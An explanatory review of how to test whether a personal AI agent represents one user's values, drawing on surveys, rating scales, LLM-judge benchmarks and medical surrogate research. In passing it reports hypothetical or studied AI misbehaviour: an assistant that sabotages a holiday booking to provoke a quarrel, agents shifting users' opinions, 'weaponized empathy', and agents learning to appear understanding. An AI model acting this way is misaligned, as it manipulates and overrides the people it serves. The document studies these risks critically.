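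When Bardi and colleagues looked at each value separately, events predicted the amount of change only for tradition, and did not predict its direction. They suggest that a shock may make some people more devout and lead others to lose their faith. So if the engineer's father dies, her agent has a reason to ask about her priorities but no basis for guessing her answer.

Group averages can hide this kind of change. *An exploratory analysis of changes in work values among nurses* compared 199 nurses' scores from before their first pregnancy with their scores at the time of the survey. The average for intrinsic work values did not change significantly, yet 44 nurses' scores had risen by at least a point and 74 had fallen. Some of these changes will be noise.

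A change in values can also be temporary. Bardi and colleagues cite a study in which people valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to their earlier level. If an agent had updated their profiles that autumn, the profiles would soon have been out of date.

### When to renew a profile and when to ask

The Dutch results suggest that, for most adults, a questionnaire from three years ago is nearly as informative as last year's. The main reason to repeat it every year is to reduce noise by averaging the results, which an agent can't do if it overwrites the profile each time. If one sitting has a reliability of 0.53, the average of two has 0.69, provided the person's values have stayed the same.

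The agent also needs a threshold for treating a difference as real. If the noise is normally distributed, 95% of the differences between two sittings by an unchanged person fall within

1.96 × √(2 × (1 − r))

standard deviations of zero, where r is the reliability. With r at 0.90, the threshold is 0.88 standard deviations. With r at 0.53, it is 1.90, so the engineer's caring score could move by more than a standard deviation without any change in her. After a serious event the agent should ask sooner than planned, then again some months later before it discards the old profile.

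The kidney studies suggest that people are least consistent when choosing between options that their past choices suggest they value almost equally. But an agent that asked about every close decision would be a nuisance. If the engineer barely prefers one train to another, the agent can pick either. Two jobs may be close because each serves something she cares about deeply, and then a wrong guess would matter much more. The agent should save its questions for close decisions that matter to her and that she can't easily reverse. In the job deadline case, nobody can reach her when the decision is due, so the agent has to ask her beforehand.

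Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* sketches an untested design for "guardian angels" that warn people before they do something they could seriously regret. Keswani and colleagues suggest that when people keep reversing themselves but seem to deliberate carefully, a system could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies.

### When a person wants incompatible things

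*The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on AI alignment, describes a person as a set of parts with different motives, and a process that turns those motives into actions. "What she wants" could mean what the process produces, what the individual parts want or what a better process would produce. Suppose a developer could measure how much three parts of the engineer want each of three jobs:

| | City job | Job near her father | Remote job |
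|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Devotion to her father | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Wish for a quiet life | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Adding up the scores selects the city job. A majority vote selects the job near her father, which two of the three parts put first. A rule that protects the least satisfied part selects the remote job, where the lowest score is 4. All three jobs are Pareto-optimal, meaning no part could gain without another losing, so requiring Pareto optimality doesn't exclude any of them. Even with complete and noiseless data, the developer in this example can't determine from the data whose wish counts.

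The essay objects to each obvious solution. An agent that follows whatever the person decides will neglect some parts of her, and one that works out a better compromise may override her. In the essay's example, an assistant asked to book a couple's holiday concludes that its user secretly wants to leave her partner, so it picks a horrible place to provoke a quarrel. Asking people how they want their conflicts resolved doesn't solve the problem, because those wishes can conflict too. For example, the engineer may want to be less ambitious and also be proud of her ambition.

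No data support these arguments, and the holiday assistant has far more freedom than anyone should give a personal agent. Following the engineer's decision is a defensible default, since she lives with the result and can correct it. But the developer should state that this is a choice about whose wish counts. A test that compares the agent's actions with her decisions will count every difference as an error, even one that served a part of her that she usually overrules.

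Conflict between values may also be a sign that a profile will soon be out of date. Bardi and colleagues reason that someone who comes to care more about both obedience and independence will feel discomfort whenever a superior asks for something objectionable, and will eventually give one of the two values less weight. *Value incoherence precedes value change* reports the pattern in its title for children and adolescents.

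### Recording values after reflection

If the engineer's first answers conflict, a developer can ask her to think about the conflict and record what she concludes. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a method called Moral Graph Elicitation for collecting such considered values from many people:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in answering a specific request, such as a parent's question about disobedient children.
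2. The process condenses the interview into a "values card", a short text that says what the participant would pay attention to when choosing.
3. Participants judge which of two cards is wiser for that situation. Their judgements link the cards into a "moral graph".

The method follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, needing it to be open is only a practical condition, but wanting it to allow intimacy expresses a value. A card also gives an agent more guidance than a word such as "freedom". For example, on a question about abortion, one participant's criterion was whether the advice would encourage the person to make her own choice without imposing another agenda.

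Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans with three divisive requests. Of these participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and participants said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. The method was meant to produce a shared standard for AI models, but a developer could adapt it to one person. The engineer might compare two of her own cards, "paying for good care" and "being there in person", first for a period when her father is stable and then for his last weeks. Unlike a list of scores, her graph would record which value takes priority in which circumstances. The trial tested the group method, so it is not evidence that a personal graph would predict her decisions.

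The main objection is that reflection depends on how someone prompts it. An interview that leaves participants with clearer values may have uncovered those values or helped to create them. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chan and colleagues in which kidney judgements varied with the kind of feedback people received and who gave it. Forethought's proposed reflection coach would choose its questions partly from the person's tone of voice and push back where that seemed helpful, so the designer's own views could easily influence the person's reflection.

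A developer can measure this dependence. The engineer answers a set of dilemmas twice, and between the two sittings she reflects on a randomly chosen half of them. If she changes 30% of her answers to the dilemmas she reflected on and 15% of her answers to the rest, about half of the changes in the first group would probably have happened without reflection. The developer can then vary the interview, opening some sessions with her father's needs and others with her plans for herself. The developer has the most reason to treat a conclusion as her own if she reaches it either way and still holds it a month later.

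### When the agent changes its user

An agent may talk to its user every day, which gives it more opportunity to change their values than a short interview would. *The self-unalignment problem* points out that a system that has learned what wins a person's approval could win more of it by changing the person. In its example, someone asks an assistant to make them more productive at work, and the assistant could succeed by making them care less about friends, family, sports and art.

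Maurice Jakesch and colleagues measured a small shift of this kind in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). About 1,500 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected the opinions in the posts and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards. The experiment measured attitudes to one topic straight after one writing task, so it doesn't show that months with an agent would change someone's values. A test of a personal agent still has to allow for that possibility.

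Suppose the agent's choices match 60% of the answers the engineer gave before she started using it, and 80% of her answers to the same questions a year later. If the agent hasn't changed, the improvement came entirely from changes in her answers. If the developer has updated it, comparing the new version's choices with her original answers can help explain the improvement. If the new version matches 75% of them, the update brought it closer to the views she held at the start. If it still matches only 60%, the agent may have adapted to her new views or helped to produce them.

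This comparison requires a record of her answers from before she first used the agent, kept hidden from it. She should answer twice at the start so that the developer knows how much her answers vary without the agent. Some of the questions should concern subjects the agent never discusses with her. If her answers move towards its recommendations on the subjects they discuss and stay the same on the rest, that is evidence of influence, though not proof, because something else in her life may have affected her views on only those subjects. Testing similar people who don't use the agent would show how much answers change in an ordinary year.

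The agent's influence is not always a fault. It may have told her what a private nurse costs, and she may be glad she changed her mind. Her original answers show the change, but the agent has no reason to hold her to them. It can show her both answers and ask which she stands by.

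## Ratings of how well an agent represents someone

When the engineer's answers change, only she can say which one she stands by. That is also a reason to judge a personal agent by asking the person it represents. Suppose her calendar, purchases and questionnaire scores all suggest that being near her father matters most to her, but after careful thought she says it doesn't. Those records may help a developer predict what she will do, but they don't give anyone the authority to overrule her about what she values. She also knows reasons that aren't in the data, and she has to live with the agent's decisions.

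Only the user can correct some of an agent's mistakes. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK helped build agents to represent them in decisions about home energy. One participant pointed out a health condition that could make turning the heating down a problem. Another would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows". In two cases, an agent supported a cheaper tariff for struggling households although its user did not. Agents gave up that position only once their descriptions included the user's preference for other kinds of help.

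But if the engineer says that an agent represents her well, she is making a claim about the agent as well as about her own values. She has authority on her values, but she can be as wrong as anyone else about what the agent does, including in situations where she has never seen it act.

### A scale for perceived alignment

Hegemann and colleagues developed the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to make such ratings comparable between studies. Users rate 13 statements about an agent from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In shortened form, the statements are:

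| Value understanding: the agent… | Value manifestation: the agent… |
|---|---|
| Understands its effect on me | Wants a different outcome from mine |
| Grasps the meaning of our interaction | Disappointed me in how it took my input |
| Understands as a human would | Prefers an action that I reject |
| Can see things from my position | Led me away from my wishes |
| Understands the world | Produced something other than I aimed for |
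| Has an identity like mine | |
| Knows the reasons for my preferences | |
| Noticed that our approaches differed | |

The manifestation statements are all negative, so researchers reverse those ratings before averaging each column. The overall score is the mean of the two averages, which can differ. If the agent picks the city job because it thinks the engineer is ambitious, she might give it a high score for manifestation and a low one for understanding. An agent that describes her dilemma perfectly but accepts the wrong job might get the opposite scores.

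Hegemann and colleagues started with 1,429 statements from 79 publications on related subjects, such as teamwork with AI. They removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, and seven experts helped them cut the rest to 106. About 600 people then rated all 106 after watching or reading one of six scenarios. They looked for groups of statements that people answered alike and kept 15, then dropped two after testing a new sample, leaving 13. Cronbach's alpha was 0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for manifestation.

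Two pairs of scenarios also tested whether the scale could distinguish good behaviour from bad. In one pair, a self-driving car turned left either carefully or riskily. In the other, a travel assistant either planned a budget trip to London, England, or mistakenly planned a trip to London, Ontario, that ignored the budget. The better version scored higher on manifestation by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel assistant. The differences in understanding were smaller, at 0.24 and 0.45.

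Nearly everyone prefers a careful driver and the right city, so this check doesn't show that the scale can detect an agent that suits one user but not another. No participant rated an agent built from their own data. Hegemann and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on such scenarios rather than working systems. In *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on AI copies of people, Brunet (2026) distinguishes fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness. Some of the scale's statements, such as the one about understanding as a human would, concern general human-likeness.

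Part of the division between the columns may come from positive and negative phrasing, because someone who tends to agree with whatever they read will score an agent high on understanding and low on manifestation. Both columns also correlate at about 0.6 with trust in the system, and users can trust a capable agent that doesn't know them.

The scale has no norms, so nobody can say whether a score of 4 is good. Researchers can only compare scores between agents, versions or dates. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might one day train agents on the ratings, but they warn that an agent trained this way may learn to appear understanding. They recommend adding measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

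### When a chatbot explains someone's values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied what people think of an AI system's account of their values. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional contacts and gave them a chatbot called Day to talk to as a friend. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages over 24 days. Day's instructions did not mention values. Participants also filled in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

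The researchers then had language models map the topics each person had discussed, answer questions in that person's voice, and complete the questionnaire on that person's behalf, explaining the answers. Participants judged the results in a long interview. On average, they rated the map 3.95 out of 5 for how accurately it represented their values.

For the answers in their own voice, they rated four unlabelled versions from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Two of the five questions concerned wealth and community, and participants had supplied the other three themselves. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the ratings were:

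| Basis of the answer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats with Day | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| Views opposite to the person's | 35% |

The 77% is less impressive given that the version with random values scored 51%. Participants sometimes gave the random version middling ratings because it was "nice" or general enough to suit anyone. By design, the ratings also covered both the position an answer took and how it sounded, so the four-point advantage of chats over questionnaire scores may reflect imitation of the person's writing style. None of the versions came from another participant's data. Such a version might well have scored above 51%, because real people's values probably overlap more than random ones do.

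The questionnaire predictions have the same difficulty. On a six-point scale, a model's answers came within one point of the person's own 63.6% of the time overall and 75% of the time for independent thinking. But the independent-thinking predictions scored only 0.01 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement). This is probably because most participants rated independent thinking highly, so the model could come close without telling them apart. Its highest kappa was 0.48, for humility. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire to the one from the model.

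Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. This is an opinion about AI in general, and the model's explanations may have influenced it. One participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. After reading the explanation, he agreed: "this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. He may also have learned something about himself, as did participants who realised they had misread a question, and we can't tell from the interview which happened.

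The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system sounds caring and perceptive to steer people or extract information from them. A system can reflect someone's values accurately and still act against their interests. The researchers suggest that a system should show its uncertainty, the reasons against its conclusions and the messages each inference is based on, so that users can challenge its conclusions.

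### Building an agent with its user

A user who helps build an agent gets many chances to correct it. In Fell's study, GPT-5 wrote a description of each participant from a survey about their values, personality and home. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, responded to three energy scenarios and compared their responses with the agent's. If the two sets of responses differed significantly, the researcher had the description updated from the participant's comments and repeated the test. Later, participants and agents responded separately to five new scenarios.

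Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. On the new scenarios, some agents took the same side as their user every time and others almost never did. Agents matched their users most often on scenarios where the participants agreed with one another, and least often where opinions were divided. The agents never chose the neutral option, although some participants did. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the user against.

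The high ratings are understandable because participants had not seen their agents' new answers, and most had seen the agent agree with them by the end of the interview. They also hadn't seen the other agents, so they couldn't know how similar the agents were to one another.

These figures do not establish that taking part raised trust without raising accuracy, because Fell had no comparison group. Participants might have rated the agents just as highly if someone else had built them. Fell also treats the opinions as changeable, because few people have settled views on energy tariffs, so some disagreements between participants and their agents may come from the participants' own inconsistency. A proper experiment would let a random half of the participants correct their descriptions and give the rest agents made from the same survey without corrections. If the first group gave higher ratings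 but its agents predicted new answers no better, participation would have raised trust without raising accuracy.

### Why people agree too easily

Fell proposes several explanations for the high ratings but did not test them separately. One is the Barnum effect, in which people accept a general statement as personal because it is presented as being about them. The agents tended to justify their answers with principles that few people reject, such as choice and transparency, while the participants were more likely to mention a family member or a television programme. One participant opposed a proposal because a sick child might not be able to keep warm, but their agent supported it, with "strong transparency and safeguards". Helping to build the agent may strengthen the effect, because users have watched their own details go into it.

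Flattery also makes people more likely to agree with a description of themselves. The descriptions were mostly complimentary, and participants were sometimes torn between enjoying the praise and correcting it. One participant wasn't sure she was calm and emotionally stable, as her description said. If a user leaves such a compliment uncorrected, the agent will represent them as slightly better than they are.

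Pride in their own work may raise users' ratings further. Fell refers to the "IKEA effect", people's preference for things they helped to make. Users also sometimes move towards the agent's view, and a rating taken then would be high even though the agent had disagreed with them. One participant thought that people on a cheaper tariff should have to use energy at particular times. After the agent pointed out how hard that could be for some households, the participant praised it for capturing "everything that I would want".

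### Rating without labels

A blind comparison can remove much of this false agreement. The engineer rates decisions by her own agent, by an agent with a stranger's value profile and by a generic one, without knowing which is which:

1. The researcher picks decisions on which people disagree and gives all three agents the same facts about her situation. Only the value profile differs: hers, a randomly chosen stranger's or none.
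2. An editor puts the outputs into the same tone and length and removes phrases taken from the profiles. Otherwise she might recognise her agent by its style or by a sentence she wrote herself.
3. She writes down her own answer, so that the researcher can tell later whether an output changed her mind. She then rates the outputs in random order. The person running the session doesn't know their sources either.
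4. The researcher repeats this over many decisions and several strangers, then subtracts the average ratings.

Suppose the averages, on a scale from 1 to 6, are:

| Agent | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Her own | 4.8 |
| Strangers' | 4.5 |
| Generic | 4.1 |

She rates her own agent 0.7 points above the generic one, but she also rates agents built from strangers' profiles 0.4 points above it. That 0.4 comes from having any profile at all, perhaps because the advice sounds more personal or more flattering. Only the remaining 0.3 is evidence that the agent represents her. Vague or flattering language should raise the ratings of her agent and the strangers' about equally, so subtracting one from the other largely removes its effect. If she can't tell which agent she helped to build, pride should also have little effect on her ratings.

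The choice of strangers affects how hard the test is. In Yun and colleagues' study, the version based on chats beat the opposite version by 42 points but the random version by only 26. An agent for someone of the engineer's own age, sex and country would be harder to beat than a random stranger's. If her agent beats random strangers' agents but not that one, it may reflect little about her beyond what she shares with her demographic group.

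Establishing a difference of 0.3 also takes many ratings. If the difference on a single decision typically varies by 1.5 points around its average, she would have to rate about 96 decisions to distinguish 0.3 from chance at the usual 95% level. Choosing the more faithful of two outputs is quicker than rating both. If she picks her own agent's output over a stranger's in 15 of 20 pairs, random choices would produce a result at least that good only about 2% of the time.

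The design can't remove every bias. If the engineer described herself in the questionnaire as the daughter she would like to be, her agent will act on that description, and she may prefer its decisions to those of the strangers' agents because they match her self-image.

### Friends and relatives as judges

People close to the engineer have seen how she behaves when she isn't describing herself. Brunet treats a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different measuring instruments, and conjectures that over a long period someone close can detect failures that a stranger would miss. A participant in Yun and colleagues' study similarly said that a friend's description gets its depth from more than a month of noticing how someone responds to things.

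Brunet's proposed test asks a judge to tell the original person from the copy. The judge's advantage is

advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|

so a friend who correctly picks out the engineer's own answers 70% of the time has an advantage of 0.4. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and an advantage of zero. A stranger may score zero simply because they don't know her, so an agent that fools strangers hasn't shown that it resembles her. A friend, on the other hand, may score well by spotting phrases that sound like a machine, so this test needs neutral wording too.

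People close to the engineer may still misjudge how well an agent represents her. Her aunt, who believes that daughters should look after their parents, might call the agent that picks the nearer job more faithful. A friend may assume that the two of them are alike. Families already speak for patients who can't speak for themselves, but a developer should test relatives before using their ratings. Each relative predicts some of the engineer's held-out answers, and the developer checks whether the predictions capture how she differs from the average person. If they don't, that relative's opinion of the agent deserves no more weight than a stranger's. A colleague who passes this test on questions about work may still know nothing about her family.

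### Language models as judges

A language model can judge thousands of responses, far more than a friend would have time to read. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Each of its 403 scenarios contains a history of conversations with a user, a new request and two responses. One response uses the history properly, and the other contains a deliberate error. In one scenario, a user first wants something online-only but later prefers a hybrid version, so a response that insists on online-only is out of date. The model sees one response at a time and decides whether it makes correct use, too little use or too much use of what is known about the user.

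Two people and several models judged the same 100 scenarios. The first three columns show the percentage of errors they recognised, and the last shows how often they rejected a correct response:

| Judge | Too little use (36 cases) | Too much use (40) | Wrong information or weight (24) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, average | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
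| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

People detected 34 of the 36 cases where a response had failed to personalise, while Kimi K2.5 detected 23. Kimi was better at detecting excessive personalisation, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct responses. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but did not publish its results separately, so Kimi is the best only among the models with published results.

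Recognition rates need a baseline here too, because a judge that always answered "too much" would recognise 67.7% of the errors across the whole benchmark, slightly more than Kimi's 66.5%, while rejecting every correct response. Kimi still recognised 63.5% of errors when it saw only the request and the response, so its rate hardly depended on knowing about the user. The user's history made more difference for GLM-5, raising its rate from 46.7% to 64.3%.

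The models often detected a problem but misclassified it. They labelled 26.6% of the failures to use relevant information as using too much information. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly, which suggests that weighing a fact was harder for the models than finding it. They picked the correct response 89% of the time when comparing two side by side, but ranked it higher in only 63% of pairs when scoring each response separately. A developer who uses a model as a judge would therefore probably get more accurate results by having it compare an agent's output with output from an agent that represents a stranger, instead of grading each alone.

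These results are still only weak evidence about judging someone's values. A language model wrote the dialogues, and the two people were volunteers judging fictional users. The design of each scenario determined the correct label. The task is mostly to decide whether something a user once said still applies, which a judge can do without knowing what the user would sacrifice for it.

Hegemann and colleagues note that it is an open question whether a model's ratings match a user's own. Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked a rater against human readers and found only moderate agreement. To test a model's ratings, a developer can have the model and many users rate the same outputs, with each user rating on their own behalf. The developer can then subtract the users' average rating of each output from both the model's and the users' ratings, and compare the results.

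## Testing an agent's decisions against the person's own

Anyone who rates an agent's decision has already seen it, so the agent may have swayed them. In a decision test, the engineer decides first, in private. The developer then gives the agent the same situation and checks whether it makes the same decision.

### What the test set needs

Suppose that for three months the engineer logs which invitations she declines, what she spends money on, which nurse she hires and whose call she returns first. For each decision she notes the options, what she knew at the time and why she chose as she did. The agent must not see any of this, but her other data can reveal it. If she hired the nurse in March and the contract is in her inbox, an agent that reads her inbox can find out whom she chose. The developer therefore has to restrict the agent to data from before each decision.

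Three months may not include any decisions about a job or surgery. The developer can fill these gaps with realistic dilemmas based on her circumstances, but should report those results separately, because what she says she would do may differ from what she does. The developer should repeat some dilemmas weeks later to measure how consistent her answers are. Her reasons help identify cases where the agent made the same choice as she did, but for the wrong reason.

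The log also has to include every option she saw, because the agent's choice isn't comparable to hers if it chose from a different list of nurses. In one of the 19 studies in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, by Peng and colleagues, people showed an attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. The simulations of those people did not show the effect, and they predicted individual choices with less than 60% accuracy.

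The decisions should come from several areas of life, partly because people want different things from an agent in each. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional matters, and many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say. So the engineer should also record whether she would have wanted the agent to ask her. An agent that picks the right hospital without asking has still made a mistake if she wanted to decide herself.

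Finally, the set needs many decisions on which she disagrees with the majority. The developer can find them by giving the same dilemmas to other people and keeping the dilemmas on which people disagree.

### Why unanimous cases carry no information

Doctors often rely on a surrogate, usually a relative, to decide for a patient who can't. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study in which 200 patients and their surrogates separately answered questions about treatment for a hypothetical stroke. Surrogates matched patients 76.5% of the time over four scenarios. For three of them, the published counts allow a comparison with giving every patient the same answer:

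| Choice | Surrogates correct | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

The 96% is misleading because 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates identified only one of the five who did not. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.18 in this scenario, the highest of the four.

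When everyone gives the same answer, an agent that has learned the engineer's values and one that has learned only the majority view will make the same prediction. In a test of individual alignment, unanimous cases therefore raise the score without showing whether the agent has learned the engineer's values. They can still expose an incompetent or dangerous agent, so a developer may want them in a separate safety test.

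### A test with 200 decisions

Suppose the engineer has made 200 yes-or-no decisions. A generic agent, which knows the facts of each situation but not her values, matches her on 140. Her personal agent differs from the generic one on 40 decisions and matches her on 28 of those.

| | Generic agent right | Generic agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent right | 128 | 28 | 156 |
| Personal agent wrong | 12 | 32 | 44 |
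| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The personal agent matches her on 78% of decisions, compared with 70% for the generic one. On 160 decisions the two agents agree, so those can't favour either. If her profile were useless, the personal agent should be right on about half of the other 40. The sign test calculates how often 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 12, in either direction:

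p = 2 × [C(40,28) + C(40,29) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.017

where C(40,k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 40 tosses. A result this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The size of the gain is less certain. The estimate is 8 percentage points, but anything from 2 to 14 would be consistent with the data.

If the generic agent always gives the majority answer, the table also shows how well the personal agent predicts when the engineer disagrees with the majority. She disagrees 60 times. Her agent predicts 28 of these disagreements, misses the other 32, and predicts 12 more that do not occur.

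If the developer adds 200 decisions on which everyone agrees, and both agents get them all right, their scores rise to 89% and 85%. The sign test still depends on the same 40 decisions, so its p-value doesn't change.

The sign test assumes the decisions are independent. If 15 of the 40 are variations on how much to spend on her father's care, a single correct fact about her could settle all 15, and the p-value would then overstate the evidence. The developer also needs a reassignment test to show that the profile helped because it was hers.

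The other comparison is with the engineer herself. Suppose she faces 60 of the decisions again and makes the same choice on 51 of them, or 85%. Dividing 78 by 85 can make the agent look closer to the limit than it is, as in Twin-2K-500, so the developer should estimate the best score any agent could achieve:

- If she has a usual answer to every decision and departs from it equally often on each, the best possible score is about 92%.
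- If she chooses at random on 30% of decisions and never wavers on the rest, it is 85%.

The best possible score is therefore 15 to 22 points above the generic agent's 70%, if her values haven't changed and she isn't just remembering her first answers. The personal agent gained 8 of those points, which is 37% to 53% of the possible improvement.

### Many users and the worst served

With 100 users, a developer can repeat the test for each and average the gains. But a mean gain of 8 points could come from 80 users who gain 12 points and 20 who lose 8. So the developer should also report how many users do worse with a personal agent than with the generic one, and the average result for the worst-served tenth of users.

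That tenth will always look bad partly by chance. With 200 decisions per person, each measured gain has a typical error of about 3 points. Even if everyone truly gained 8 points, the ten users with the lowest results would average a gain of less than 3 points. To avoid this, the developer can identify the worst-served users using half of the decisions and measure their gain on the other half.

The users an agent serves worst may belong to the same demographic group. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. It notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. An algorithm can't determine from a missing order whether the patient wants resuscitation or distrusts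 the hospital. Developers should therefore compare results between groups as well as between individuals.

### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Medicine has the longest record of testing one person's decisions on behalf of another. Under the standard of "substituted judgment", a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin appointed by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

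Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a crude rule based on opinion surveys. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't otherwise. In scenarios where it could be compared with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than those in the full review. Since the rule makes the same prediction for every patient in a scenario, predicting the most common answer to each scenario would have been right at least as often as the rule, and so at least as often as surrogates who had known the patient for years.

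One explanation for surrogates' errors is that they often try to do what is best for the patient rather than predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review that found better accuracy when researchers told relatives to use substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would. Instructions matter for agents too, because an agent that tries to do what is best for the engineer can fail a test of what she would choose.

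It is less clear whether discussing treatment preferences makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues report that it did not. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know". But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which found a median accuracy of 71% across studies, lists two small studies with the opposite result. Surrogates were more accurate in one if they had discussed preferences with the patient, and in the other if they had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher. Any benefit may depend on whether the conversation covers the decision that later comes up.

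Patients' own inconsistency also limits how accurate a surrogate can be. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. These figures overstate how often any two answers differ, because some studies asked up to seven times and counted a patient who changed only once. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Their least stable preference was about extending life, which matters most for decisions about life-saving treatment. Only 61% consistently gave it the same importance, compared with at least 80% for each of five other preferences, such as being comfortable.

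### Predictors built from a patient's own words

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea of a population-based predictor into a formal proposal. A large survey would record people's characteristics and treatment preferences, and an algorithm would use these to predict what a similar patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* notes that Rid and Wendler's claim of accuracy concerned the "average person". Critics objected that such a prediction ignores the patient's own reasons.

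*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, social media posts, transcribed conversations with doctors, past treatment decisions, answers to questionnaires and choices in experiments designed for the purpose. Relatives could add what they know. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how sure they would be and how much they would want their family to decide.

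They had not built the system, and they suggested that it need only do somewhat better than surrogates, whose accuracy they described as close to chance. But Shalowitz and colleagues' rule had already matched surrogates' accuracy without using any personal data, so a personalised model would have to beat that rule to show that the data helped.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that such a model is unnecessary if the patient's files contain statements about the decision, because family and doctors can read those directly. Fine-tuning also removes context, such as whether the patient was joking, whom they were talking to and how long ago they said it. If the files contain no relevant statements, the model will fall back on what people in general say but express it in the patient's voice. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds relevant statements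 and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources.

The argument is strong where the files contain a clear statement, but many decisions fall between the two cases. A hundred small choices about comfort, risk and independence might together indicate what a patient would want, even if none mentions ventilators. Marchegiani would count much of that inference as a population-level correlation that doesn't rest on the patient's own values, so the disagreement is partly about what justifies a decision. A test could settle the part about accuracy by giving the same held-out choices to a fine-tuned model, a relative with the search tool and a predictor that uses only demographics.

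Other critics say that trivial changes to a prompt's wording can change the model's answer, or that social media posts may not reflect someone's real views. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that the predictor should be compared with the alternatives, which also make mistakes. They concede that nobody can fully validate predictions for incapacitated patients, because these patients can't confirm the answer, may die, and may have changed if they recover. The best available evidence comes from competent people's answers to hypothetical scenarios and from people close to losing capacity. A personal agent's developer has an easier task, because the user can usually answer.

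*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographics, another used data likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer personal information. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. Earp and colleagues point out that two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had criticized their proposal.

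The demographic model also beat the partners, so beating them did not require knowing the individual. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, which used the Swiss part of the same survey, provides a better comparison. It found that 65.2% of respondents wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everyone would be right about 65% of the time. The best model therefore beats that baseline by about five points, although the two samples may differ somewhat.

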